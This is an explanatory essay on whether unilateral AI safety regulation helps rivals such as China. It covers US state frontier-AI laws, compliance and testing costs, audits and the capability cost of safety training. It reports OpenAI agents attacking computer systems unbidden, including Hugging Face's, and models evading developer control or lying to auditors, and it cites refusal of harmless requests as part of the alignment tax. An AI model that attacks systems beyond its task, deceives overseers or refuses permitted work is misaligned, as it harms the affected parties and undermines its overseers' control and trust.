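# Does unilateral AI safety regulation hand an advantage to foreign rivals?

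## What is the claim that safety rules help foreign rivals?

AI safety rules are legal duties that a government places on AI developers to lower the risk of serious harm. They range from requiring developers to publish a safety policy to banning them from training more powerful systems. Regulation is unilateral when a country imposes such rules on its own developers without a matching commitment from its rivals. A common objection is that this gives those rivals an advantage. In American debate, the rival is nearly always China. The objection mostly concerns frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

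Both American parties have talked about AI in these terms for some time. Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect examples in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, although they reject the argument. Vice President JD Vance has worried that a country that pauses for safety could end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, thinks that faster innovation will beat China and that European-style regulation gets in its way. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has warned that a country behind on AI will fall behind in everything else. Schumer's warning is about the stakes and doesn't object to rules as such. The argument for light regulation also needs Cruz's claim that regulation gets in the way of innovation.

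### The argument in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, brought the argument back to the centre of American politics by publishing *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the making of their own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Under his proposal, companies would keep improving their models but take enough time to align them, which means making them behave as their developers intend, and outside evaluators would check the work.

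Much of the response from Washington was about China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, warned on CNN the next day that "China will overlap us" if the government starts to regulate AI (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). On 15 September he ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China", with serious consequences for national security. He also said that AI companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). So he objects to a slowdown that the government orders. But if lost time helps China, a voluntary delay of a month helps it as much as a mandatory one. Johnson must be assuming either that the companies would judge the right amount of caution better than Congress, or that they would not slow down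 by much.

President Donald Trump made the case more broadly. In Ireland on 13 September, he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He also suggested that winning would itself help with AI's risks, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). The next day he wrote on Truth Social that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres, and added: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (reproduced in RedState's *Trump*, 2026). Much of the argument rests on the idea in that slogan. If the first country to reach some level of capability gains a general and lasting superiority, then it is worth accepting considerable danger to avoid even a slight chance of coming second.

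About a month earlier, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, had applied the same reasoning to a policy far milder than a moratorium, arguing that holding back American model releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at real risk. The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), a conservative commentary, discusses his remark alongside Amodei's essay and opposes the slowdown.

Amodei himself grants much of the argument. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), which criticises his passage on China, reports his view that companies in democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party allows. If they slow further, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. He fears that those projects would then run the alignment risks that American companies were taking care to avoid and, if they came through unharmed, could dominate democracies militarily,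 for instance with AI-driven drones. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he also thinks a broad treaty to limit the pace of AI would be much harder to reach than a narrow one, because the incentive to break it could be enormous.

Amodei hopes that slowing down might buy "an extra year or two" for safety research, but Kumari cites reporting that puts American companies only months ahead. That helps explain why Amodei pairs the slowdown with tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against theft. He expects these measures to widen the lead, which would give American companies more room to slow down. He has not moved towards a pause since. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls stopping AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

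### The five premises

Politicians rarely spell out how a rule in Washington turns into an advantage in Beijing. The full chain has five premises:

1. The rule costs developers something, in money, staff time or the capability of their models.
2. The cost slows the development of AI in the regulated country, or slows its use.
3. The rival's developers bear no equal cost and do not slow down themselves.
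4. The regulated country's lead is small enough for the loss to matter.
5. The harm from the lost ground outweighs the safety that the rule gains.

Together, the first four premises imply that the rule helps the rival in a way that matters. Someone can accept this and still favour the rule, because help to a rival is a decisive reason against a rule only if the harm from that help exceeds the gain in safety. Later sections examine each premise.

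Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the capability, money or time that a developer gives up to make a model safer. A national alignment tax is the total across all of a country's developers. A rich company may absorb the tax without slowing down, for example by using its profits to hire more compliance staff, so evidence that a rule is expensive does not show that it causes delay.

Proponents have often relied on impressions of how the rival behaves. At a House hearing in June 2025, Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, said he suspected that there was "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC" about the risks, according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* quotes Adam Kovacevich, founder of the technology industry group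 Chamber of Progress, as saying that the Chinese government regards AI as "an existential race to win". Neither man was describing Chinese law, and China has AI rules of its own.

A country's or developer's lead over a rival is the number of months since its best model could first do what the rival's best model can do now. If the best Chinese model in September can do what the best American model could do in March, the American lead is six months. Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power* quotes Trump as saying that the United States is ahead of every other country "by a lot". His statement fits rather badly with the argument that safety rules help foreign rivals, because a country with a large lead can be delayed longer without losing it.

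A proponent can reply that AI now helps to build AI, so a month lost today may grow into a much wider gap later. Whether it does depends on how fast this self-improvement compounds. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity eventually limiting progress, and they conclude that a follower would soon catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. They accept that exponential returns would change this conclusion.

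Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, has said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted by Arbel and Tokson. Amodei fears both dangers, but favours slowing down as long as the delay is no longer than the lead over foreign rivals.

### Four kinds of rule

Johnson's statements did not consistently distinguish a moratorium from regulation in general. *US Politicians Back AI Development Despite Industry Warnings*, an article from the minor outlet Axadle, quotes him as saying that an emergency session of Congress to regulate AI would also lose the race to China. But such a session could pass almost any kind of law, and the effect on the US lead would depend on what the law required.

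Disclosure and testing rules require developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous capabilities, report incidents or let in auditors. Some American states have passed safety laws for frontier models that consist largely of such rules. In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, three of which are also of this type: risk assessments, testing with audits, and independent evaluators who work inside the company.

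A release delay keeps a finished model from the public while development continues. Zuckerberg's month would be an example. The developer loses sales during the delay, but its researchers can keep using the model and start on the next one.

An input restriction limits what goes into AI development, such as compute (the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run models) or the use of AI to do AI research. Amodei's proposed "speed limits" are input restrictions because they are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. His remaining principle, a general pacing of the frontier, could become either a release delay or an input restriction, depending on how legislators drafted it.

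A full pause stops the training of more capable models for some period. This is the natural reading of Johnson's word "moratorium", and he and Amodei agree on this proposal.

How much a safety rule helps a rival depends on the type of rule. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and its government orders a one-year pause. If the follower keeps up its pace, it catches up after six months and is six months ahead when the pause ends. Now suppose the government instead passes a disclosure law that requires developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Compliance staff do this work while training runs continue. If the paperwork makes every new model a week late and the follower keeps the same pace as before, the lead shrinks by one week in total. The argument therefore succeeds against the pause but has almost no force against the disclosure law, which causes hardly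 any delay. A disclosure law could be heavier than this one. If it gave auditors the power to block a launch, it could delay releases and would need to be judged on that basis.

### Compute, models and applications

"Losing the lead" is also ambiguous because a country can lead in compute, in the models themselves, or in applications, meaning how companies, armies and ordinary people use the models. It may be ahead in one of these and behind in another.

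The United States is in a very strong position in compute. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, a policy paper from a company with a commercial stake in the matter, says democracies have a substantial lead. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, the paper cites an analysis that puts the aggregate computing capacity of the Chinese chip designer Huawei at 4 per cent of that of its American rival Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Chinese models are still close to the frontier, which Anthropic attributes partly to smuggled chips and to American computing power that Chinese labs use through data centres abroad.

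The pattern is different for applications. Kumari, citing *Fortune*, reports that Chinese open models accounted for 41 per cent of all 2025 downloads on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, a larger share than American models had. Many of these are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. One measurement company found that some Chinese models could handle about three quarters of the engineering tasks it tracked, at roughly a fifth of the cost of American ones. American models kept their advantage on the hardest tasks. These second-hand figures concern price and popularity, but they suggest that a country can have the best models without having the most widely used ones.

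The advantage at risk depends on the type of rule. A release delay first affects applications, since customers must wait or use something they can already download. A pause affects the models themselves. A cap on compute would limit the resource in which the United States has its largest lead, whereas a disclosure law doesn't restrict compute.

### The main opposing positions

Critics dispute different parts of the argument. Arbel and Tokson hold that AI competition has no finish line, and that knowledge leaks so quickly that a leader who speeds up tends to speed up its competitors too. Such leaks allow fast-following, in which a follower advances more cheaply by learning from the leader's models, methods, data and published results. One way to do this is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Sometimes the follower needs only proof that something can be done.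 OpenAI said little about its methods when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto thinks China is too far behind for the West to lose its lead in a slowdown. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's account, which places Chinese labs close to the frontier. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he argues that a country needs factories, energy and engineers to turn higher benchmark scores into national power. He also argues that an overwhelming American lead might tempt Beijing to act before the gap became permanent.

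Others think that rules can help the country that adopts them. At the 2025 hearing, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argued that modest federal guardrails could prevent a much harsher reaction later. According to Fox Business, he said the United States lacks ready nuclear energy today largely because its regulators once overcorrected.

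## What do safety laws cost a frontier developer?

The argument's first premise is that safety rules cost developers something. Three American states have passed safety laws for frontier developers: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). California's law came first. All three follow the same core template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. They consist mainly of disclosure and testing rules.

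### What the state laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* sets out its terms. The law covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computational operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with gross revenue above $500 million a year. The law targets catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a crime or cyberattack with no meaningful human involvement, or evading its developer's control.

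A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it handles incidents. It must review the framework every year and publish any important change within 30 days. Every three months, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models.

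Smaller frontier developers have two main duties under SB 53, and large developers have them too. They must publish a transparency report before or when they release a model, and they must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer breaks its own published framework.

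New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies most of this, differing mostly in enforcement. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. Repeat violations can cost $3 million. Large developers must also register with the state, renew the registration every two years and pay a share of the regulator's running costs. New York opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026, as reported in Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

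To register, a large developer has to file only its names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts, according to Gluck. On paper, the registration rule is still the strictest in either law, because a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current filing. A developer that fails to file owes $1,000 a day.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Latham & Watkins (2026) highlight its main addition, which is that developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Neither California nor New York requires this. The audit requirement doesn't start until January 2028, which gives developers time to build one compliance programme for all three states, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety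 Law* (2026).

### Staff, compute and time

These laws mostly create work for lawyers, policy staff and safety researchers, who have to write the framework, keep it up to date, prepare the quarterly summaries and be on call to judge whether an incident is reportable. The second and third laws should add much less work than the first, because a company can write one framework and meet the shortest deadline everywhere. Some duplication remains. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) points out that the reporting deadlines differ and that only Illinois requires an outside audit.

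The extra compute a developer needs depends on how much testing it already does. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act specifies which tests a company must run, and Gluck notes that this leaves developers unsure how much testing is enough. Companies may put the required disclosures in a system card, the technical document that large developers commonly publish with a new model. For a company that already tests its models and publishes the results, the laws make an existing practice mandatory.

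SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't make developers wait for a regulator's permission to release a model. They can publish the transparency report on launch day. Illinois's audit is annual, so it isn't tied to any particular launch.

The laws also cost developers little because they are narrow. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the break-in did not trigger SB 53's reporting duty, because the law's definition of a reportable incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. One of the most serious AI incidents of the year therefore created no reporting cost under the law, which suggests that the cost is low partly because the law provides little protection.

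### What SB 1047 would have added

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a more demanding bill than SB 53, but Newsom vetoed it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the controversial provisions of SB 1047 that SB 53 left out. Before training a model, developers would have had to put protections in place, including the ability to shut it down completely. SB 1047 also required annual independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours.

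California's vetoed SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10 per cent of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of compute to train, the first penalty could have reached $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's maximum.

The duties that apply before training matter most for the race with China. SB 53 mostly requires documents when a model is released, so a late document need not interrupt research. SB 1047 would have barred a developer from starting a training run until it had finished its safety protocol, so a delay would have held back the model itself as well as its release. Critics also called SB 1047's shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, because a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

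### Estimates of the cost of testing

Testing is the duty whose cost people have tried hardest to estimate. *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024), a report from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, gives the lowest estimate, putting mandatory testing before release at less than 0.5 per cent of the upfront cost of training. Wilson (2024), an analyst at the same group, gives the arithmetic in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*. She estimates that a high-quality set of tests costs about $235,000, which is 0.12 per cent of the estimated $191 million Google spent on training Gemini and 0.3 per cent of the $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.

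Her tests include red-teaming, in which testers try to misuse the model, and uplift studies, which measure how much the model helps someone do a dangerous task such as building a bomb. The $235,000 pays for running them once but doesn't cover any costs that follow if the model fails. Wilson suggests that Congress could allow release only if a model passes or its developer reduces the risk, and a company whose model failed might have to spend weeks retraining it. Her figure is therefore too low for the policy she proposes, although SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no such pass mark.

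Scott Alexander makes a more generous estimate in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on his newsletter Astral Codex Ten. He estimates the annual budgets of two nonprofits that test AI models, METR and Apollo Research, at $5 million and $15 million, then rounds the total up to $25 million because companies pay higher salaries. He guesses that the next flagship model, which he calls GPT-6, will cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add about a thousandth to the cost.

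Alexander asked some people who work at AI laboratories whether this estimate seemed right. They said most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a total about ten times higher, or 1 per cent of training costs. He adds perhaps another 1 per cent for the next round of safety demands.

His result depends heavily on the training cost, for which he gives no source. $25 million is 0.1 per cent of $25 billion but 2.5 per cent of $1 billion. Public dollar figures for training 2026 models are scarce, but past growth in training costs allows a rough check on his guess. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites research which found that the cost of training the leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Google announced Gemini in December 2023, and three years of growth at that rate would raise its $191 million training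 cost to between $1.5 billion and $8 billion. This extrapolation is crude, since it assumes that an old trend has continued, but by this estimate Alexander's lower figure is at least three times too high.

The 1 per cent estimate is also ambiguous. If the laboratory staff meant a share of the training cost, it stays at 1 per cent for a cheaper model. If they meant ten times Alexander's $25 million, the $250 million would be a much bigger share of a smaller budget. The table gives each estimate as a share of three possible training costs: the $1 billion that Wilson cites as a forecast for 2027, the top of the extrapolated range, and Alexander's lower figure.

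| Estimated cost | Share of $1 billion | Share of $8 billion | Share of $25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $235,000 (Wilson, one set of tests) | 0.02% | 0.003% | 0.001% |
| $25 million (Alexander, a year of testing) | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| $250 million (ten times Alexander's figure) | 25% | 3% | 1% |

Only the bottom row contains percentages large enough to worry a rich company, and it uses the least certain number, which comes from the less favourable reading of an informal answer from a few unnamed employees. The table also compares a yearly testing budget with the cost of a single model. The share would be smaller for a developer that trains several large models a year and spreads the $25 million over all of them.

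The amount of money available to frontier developers is another reason to doubt that testing costs slow them down. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one round in May 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and $25 million is about 0.04 per cent of that. They also warn that frontier developers are financially fragile because their borrowing far exceeds their earnings. If investors lost confidence, a company might struggle with costs that it can now ignore.

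### Are the official figures too low?

Businesses often complain that governments' published estimates of how much work a new rule will create are too low. Rinehart (2025) tests this complaint in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. One of his cases resembles the state laws. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter. The department estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Trade associations replied that the estimate was far too low.

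Rinehart asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate how many hours compliance would take in the first year. ChatGPT's answer was 280, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140. He concludes that official estimates are probably too optimistic, though he treats the chatbots' answers only as a rough check. The answers are weak evidence that the official estimate for this rule is too low, since one was below it and another was close to it. He also cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found large errors in both directions in official estimates.

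California's official study of a different set of rules uses a wage of about $101 an hour for lawyers. If Claude's answer of 1,140 hours is right, the work would cost roughly $115,000 at that wage, assuming lawyers did all of it. The highest figure Rinehart reports for the federal rule, from the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, is $815,500 a year. So even if the official estimate were several times too low, the paperwork would not be expensive for a company with $500 million in revenue.

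### Delay and legal risk

Rohit Krishnan accepts most of Alexander's points but thinks Alexander is measuring the wrong thing. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argues that a company cannot keep safety compliance separate from its other work, because every extra person who must be consulted slows decisions and frontier AI depends on trying things quickly. His example is Facebook, where he says about 2,000 of some 80,000 employees work in the legal department. Krishnan believes they slow the business by much more than their 2.5 per cent share of the staff. He also suspects that the young researchers AI companies most want to hire will dislike working under more compliance rules.

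The mechanism is plausible, and the lab employees Alexander consulted also named complexity and delay as the main burdens. But Krishnan doesn't measure how much slower Facebook became. A legal department of that size also handles contracts, lawsuits, privacy and employment law worldwide, so it is a poor guide to the effect of one disclosure statute. Krishnan also says the department presumably prevents enough trouble to justify itself.

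The state laws could also delay launches in more specific ways. SB 53 makes a large developer liable for breaking its own framework, so a careful company may have lawyers check every launch against the framework, and may also promise less in it. Under New York's RAISE Act, the attorney general can ask a court for an injunction as well as a fine. An injunction that held up a major launch would probably cost the developer far more than the maximum fine of $3 million. Letitia James, the current attorney general, set up a unit in November 2026 to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The act is not yet in force, so it is not known how often the unit will seek injunctions.

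The federal government has already caused a longer interruption than the state laws are likely to. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and international access to Fable, the more widely used one, returned only on 1 July. The government used export controls, not a disclosure law. The same month, an executive order created a standing process for federal review of frontier models before release. Anyone worried about delay has more reason to watch that process than California's paperwork requirements.

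### What an audit needs

Illinois's audits could be the most expensive part of the three laws, depending on how thorough they are. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and the highest would rule out serious deception by the company. Depending on the level, auditors might need to interview staff and examine a model's internals, its training process and the company's governance records. Checking that the company has published its framework and met its deadlines would take far less time.

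Goyal and colleagues tested how much three resources help an auditor: access to the inside of a model, data (the number of questions the auditor can ask it) and compute. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do three auditing tasks, and varied the amount of each resource. The first task was to measure how differently a model treats two groups of people. More data and compute helped most with this, and deeper access added little. The second task was to detect when a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to another question. A probe that saw only the model's final predictions did no better than chance, however much data or compute it had.

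The third task was to detect lies told by four open-weight language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The researchers scored each probe by how reliably it ranked lies above honest replies, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no access to the model's internal layers, 0.92 with only 100 examples and access to one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 examples and one layer. Access to more layers added almost nothing.

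If real audits followed the same pattern, compute would cost very little, since the largest lie-detecting probe had only about 30,000 parameters, far fewer than the models it examined. Access would be the larger burden. Developers resist it because an auditor who can see inside a model can also leak trade secrets, and a leak to a foreign rival would also reduce the country's lead. The results suggest that a law could often limit this risk by giving auditors only partial access but letting them ask more questions. Brundage and colleagues propose that some auditors work on the company's premises under strict non-disclosure agreements, as they do in other industries.

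These experiments only partly resemble an Illinois audit. Two of the three tasks used small classifiers the researchers had built, and none involved checking whether a company follows its own safety policy. Even with full access and the most data, the lie detectors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. To get reliable answers, an auditor might need skilled staff to keep building new tests. The paper gives no dollar figures, so the cost of SB 315's audits remains unknown.

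### Do small demands grow?

Krishnan also argues that regulation works like a ratchet. Legislators begin with common-sense rules and set up an apparatus to enforce them, which then expands. He cites financial regulation after 2008 and aviation security after the 11 September 2001 attacks. If he is right, the current cost of complying with SB 53 is a poor guide to what developers will pay as regulation expands.

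Events since 2025 partly support him. When California passed SB 53, it dropped two parts of SB 1047, the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and the annual audits. New York has since adopted the deadline. Alexander predicted in Astral Codex Ten that outside audits would be among the next demands, and Illinois enacted annual audits within a year of SB 53. In July 2026, members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would require audits at the federal level.

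But lawmakers have also retreated. An earlier version of the RAISE Act set penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, and banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and Gluck's comparison of the amended law with SB 53 lists no such ban. The SB 1047 duties that lawmakers have revived involve reporting and checking. None of the three laws restores its requirement that safeguards be in place before training starts, which was the rule most likely to slow development. Krishnan concedes that most current proposals don't yet seem to do the damage he fears.

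### Rules on the users of AI

Alexander contrasts safety laws with Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination, which covered organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it. By his account, a school, hospital or business that used AI to make decisions about people would have had to assess its systems for discrimination every year, tell those people about the AI and let them appeal. He thinks such a law helps China more than SB 53 does, because it discourages ordinary organisations from using AI at all, and he sees applications as China's best chance of winning.

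A safety law for frontier developers applies to a handful of very rich companies, while a law for users applies to everyone who uses AI for the regulated purpose. Rinehart's figures for California's privacy rules illustrate the difference. The official study estimated that one requirement, a risk assessment, would take each business 120 hours and cost it $6,768. That is about a third of the hours the Commerce Department expected each AI developer to spend. But some 52,000 businesses could be subject to the California rules, and if all of them had to comply, the first year would cost $354 million. The same study expected the rules on automated decisions to cost $835 million in their first year.

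The cost also falls on organisations less able to bear it. A frontier developer already employs lawyers and can spread the cost of one safety framework over millions of customers. A small clinic that wants to use AI for scheduling or triage has to pay for its own assessment, and may decide the software isn't worth the trouble. The state safety laws avoid this problem. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that buying an ordinary AI application does not automatically subject a business to the developer's duties.

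Many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business in Colorado because of its 2024 AI act, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Colorado's experience cannot confirm that prediction, because nobody ever had to comply with the act. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to take effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law drops the annual impact assessments and the general duty of care but retains duties to disclose AI use and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The new law should take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

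It is reasonable to expect rules on users to cost more than rules on developers, because they cover more organisations. That doesn't make them mistaken, since they address a different harm. But opponents of SB 53 who point to Colorado are citing the costs of a different kind of law.

### Does military work escape the rules?

Many people who worry about losing to China are thinking mainly of weapons and intelligence. The Center for AI Policy argues that testing public models does not affect the government's ability to build and use military AI, because agencies can get a model from its developer before the public does. Wilson cites two existing ties between developers and government. Anthropic has partnered with Palantir and Amazon to supply Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies, and US Africa Command has bought OpenAI technology through Microsoft.

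If a law delays the public release of a finished model by a month, the armed forces can still use the model during that month, provided the law allows it. SB 53 makes some room for the government, since its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal activity.

The claim is too broad to apply to safety rules in general, though. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover more than public models. Both require large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally, and California defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. On a plain reading, a defence agency is a third party, so supplying it with a new frontier model could require a transparency report. The developer can redact details to protect national security, which should keep the burden small.

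During Anthropic's shutdown in June, all users lost access, although the government's order concerned only foreign users. Two weeks later, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. A badly drafted rule on public access can therefore also interrupt official users' access if the developer has no separate system for serving them.

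Early access also can't help with a model that doesn't exist yet. Wilson's examples are of agencies using commercial models or versions of them. If a law delayed the start of training, as SB 1047's duties before training could have, the military version would be late too. Even a delay only to release could have this effect if it lasted long enough, because sales to the public help pay for the next model.

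## Does making a model safer make it less capable?

Besides spending on staff and testing and accepting delays, a developer might have to give up some capability, because the changes that make a model safer could make it worse at other work. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference page on an online forum, measures this loss against the unaligned system the developer could have built instead. The loss could range from none, in which case nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version, to all of the system's performance.

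This technical alignment tax takes three main forms. Safety training can lower a model's scores on unrelated tasks, safeguards that run alongside the model use extra compute on every answer, and a cautious model refuses some harmless requests. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay by a researcher who worked on OpenAI's early alignment training, suggests converting lower scores into compute. If a safer model must write two answers and keep the better one to match the original, the tax is 100 per cent. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30 per cent, since it writes three extra answers each time. (The essay says 40 per cent, which counts the first answer as extra too.)

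### What human feedback did to GPT-3

The best-known early measurement appears in OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes how the company turned GPT-3, which continued whatever text a user typed, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. Contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the model's own answers. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings, then used reinforcement learning to adjust the first model until its answers scored well with the second.

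The last stage made the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, worse at several standard tests. With a few worked examples in the prompt, its score on SQuADv2, a reading test, fell from 69.8 to 52.0. DROP, which tests reasoning about the numbers and facts in a passage, fell from 35.3 to 27.8, and French-to-English translation fell from 39.9 to 26.6. The researchers then mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into this stage to preserve the model's earlier skills. This raised the scores to 69.9 on SQuADv2, 33.3 on DROP and 36.8 on translation.

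The remedy worked less well when the prompt contained no worked examples. In that setting, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 and recovered only to 15.2. Adding the old text also doubled the training time for this stage, but even then the stage used less than 2 per cent of the compute that had gone into training GPT-3.

InstructGPT is limited evidence of how much safety training reduces a model's capability, because OpenAI trained it mainly to be helpful. The finished model would still give advice on stealing from a grocery store.

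### The "safety tax" on reasoning models

Some more recent studies of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, have found much larger losses. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters that gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of the harmful test questions. The researchers trained it further on about 1,000 examples of safe behaviour. Training on the DirectRefusal set, in which each example was a short fixed thought followed by a refusal, cut harmful answers to 0.8 per cent. But it also roughly halved the model's average score on three maths and science tests, leaving it below the ordinary model from which s1.1-32B was built. Training on the SafeChain set, which contained long reasoning about each request, lowered the average score by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful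 answers 31 per cent of the time.

After training on SafeChain, a distilled DeepSeek model's score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, fell by only one point. Huang and colleagues suspected that the drop was small because the SafeChain examples also came from a DeepSeek model and so resembled the way the distilled model already wrote.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested that idea on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the first model, by having it rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. Training on the original examples from three datasets lowered its average reasoning score from 57.8 to between 18.5 and 40.7. Training on the rewritten examples lowered it to between 42.3 and 48.7 and made the model almost as safe. Much of the damage therefore came from training the model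 on text unlike its own, though a loss of 9 to 16 points remained.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the rest. They define the safety tax as the fall in a model's average reasoning score, or zero if the score doesn't fall. At each training step they calculate two gradients, which are the directions of change that matter for safety (g_s) and for reasoning (g_r). If the two conflict (their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative), they replace g_s with g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r. This subtracts the part of the safety change that works against reasoning. The protection is approximate because it is exact only for very small steps.

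The table gives average reasoning scores before and after safety training. Each study used its own tests, so only the changes in score are roughly comparable across studies.

| Model and safety training | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal (Huang and colleagues) | 63.40 | 32.49 | −30.91 |
| s1.1-32B, SafeChain (Huang and colleagues) | 63.40 | 56.31 | −7.09 |
| s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal (Xie and colleagues) | 57.8 | 18.5 | −39.3 |
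| s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal in the model's own words (Xie and colleagues) | 57.8 | 48.7 | −9.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, SAVeR² (Sun and colleagues) | 65.50 | 64.82 | −0.68 |
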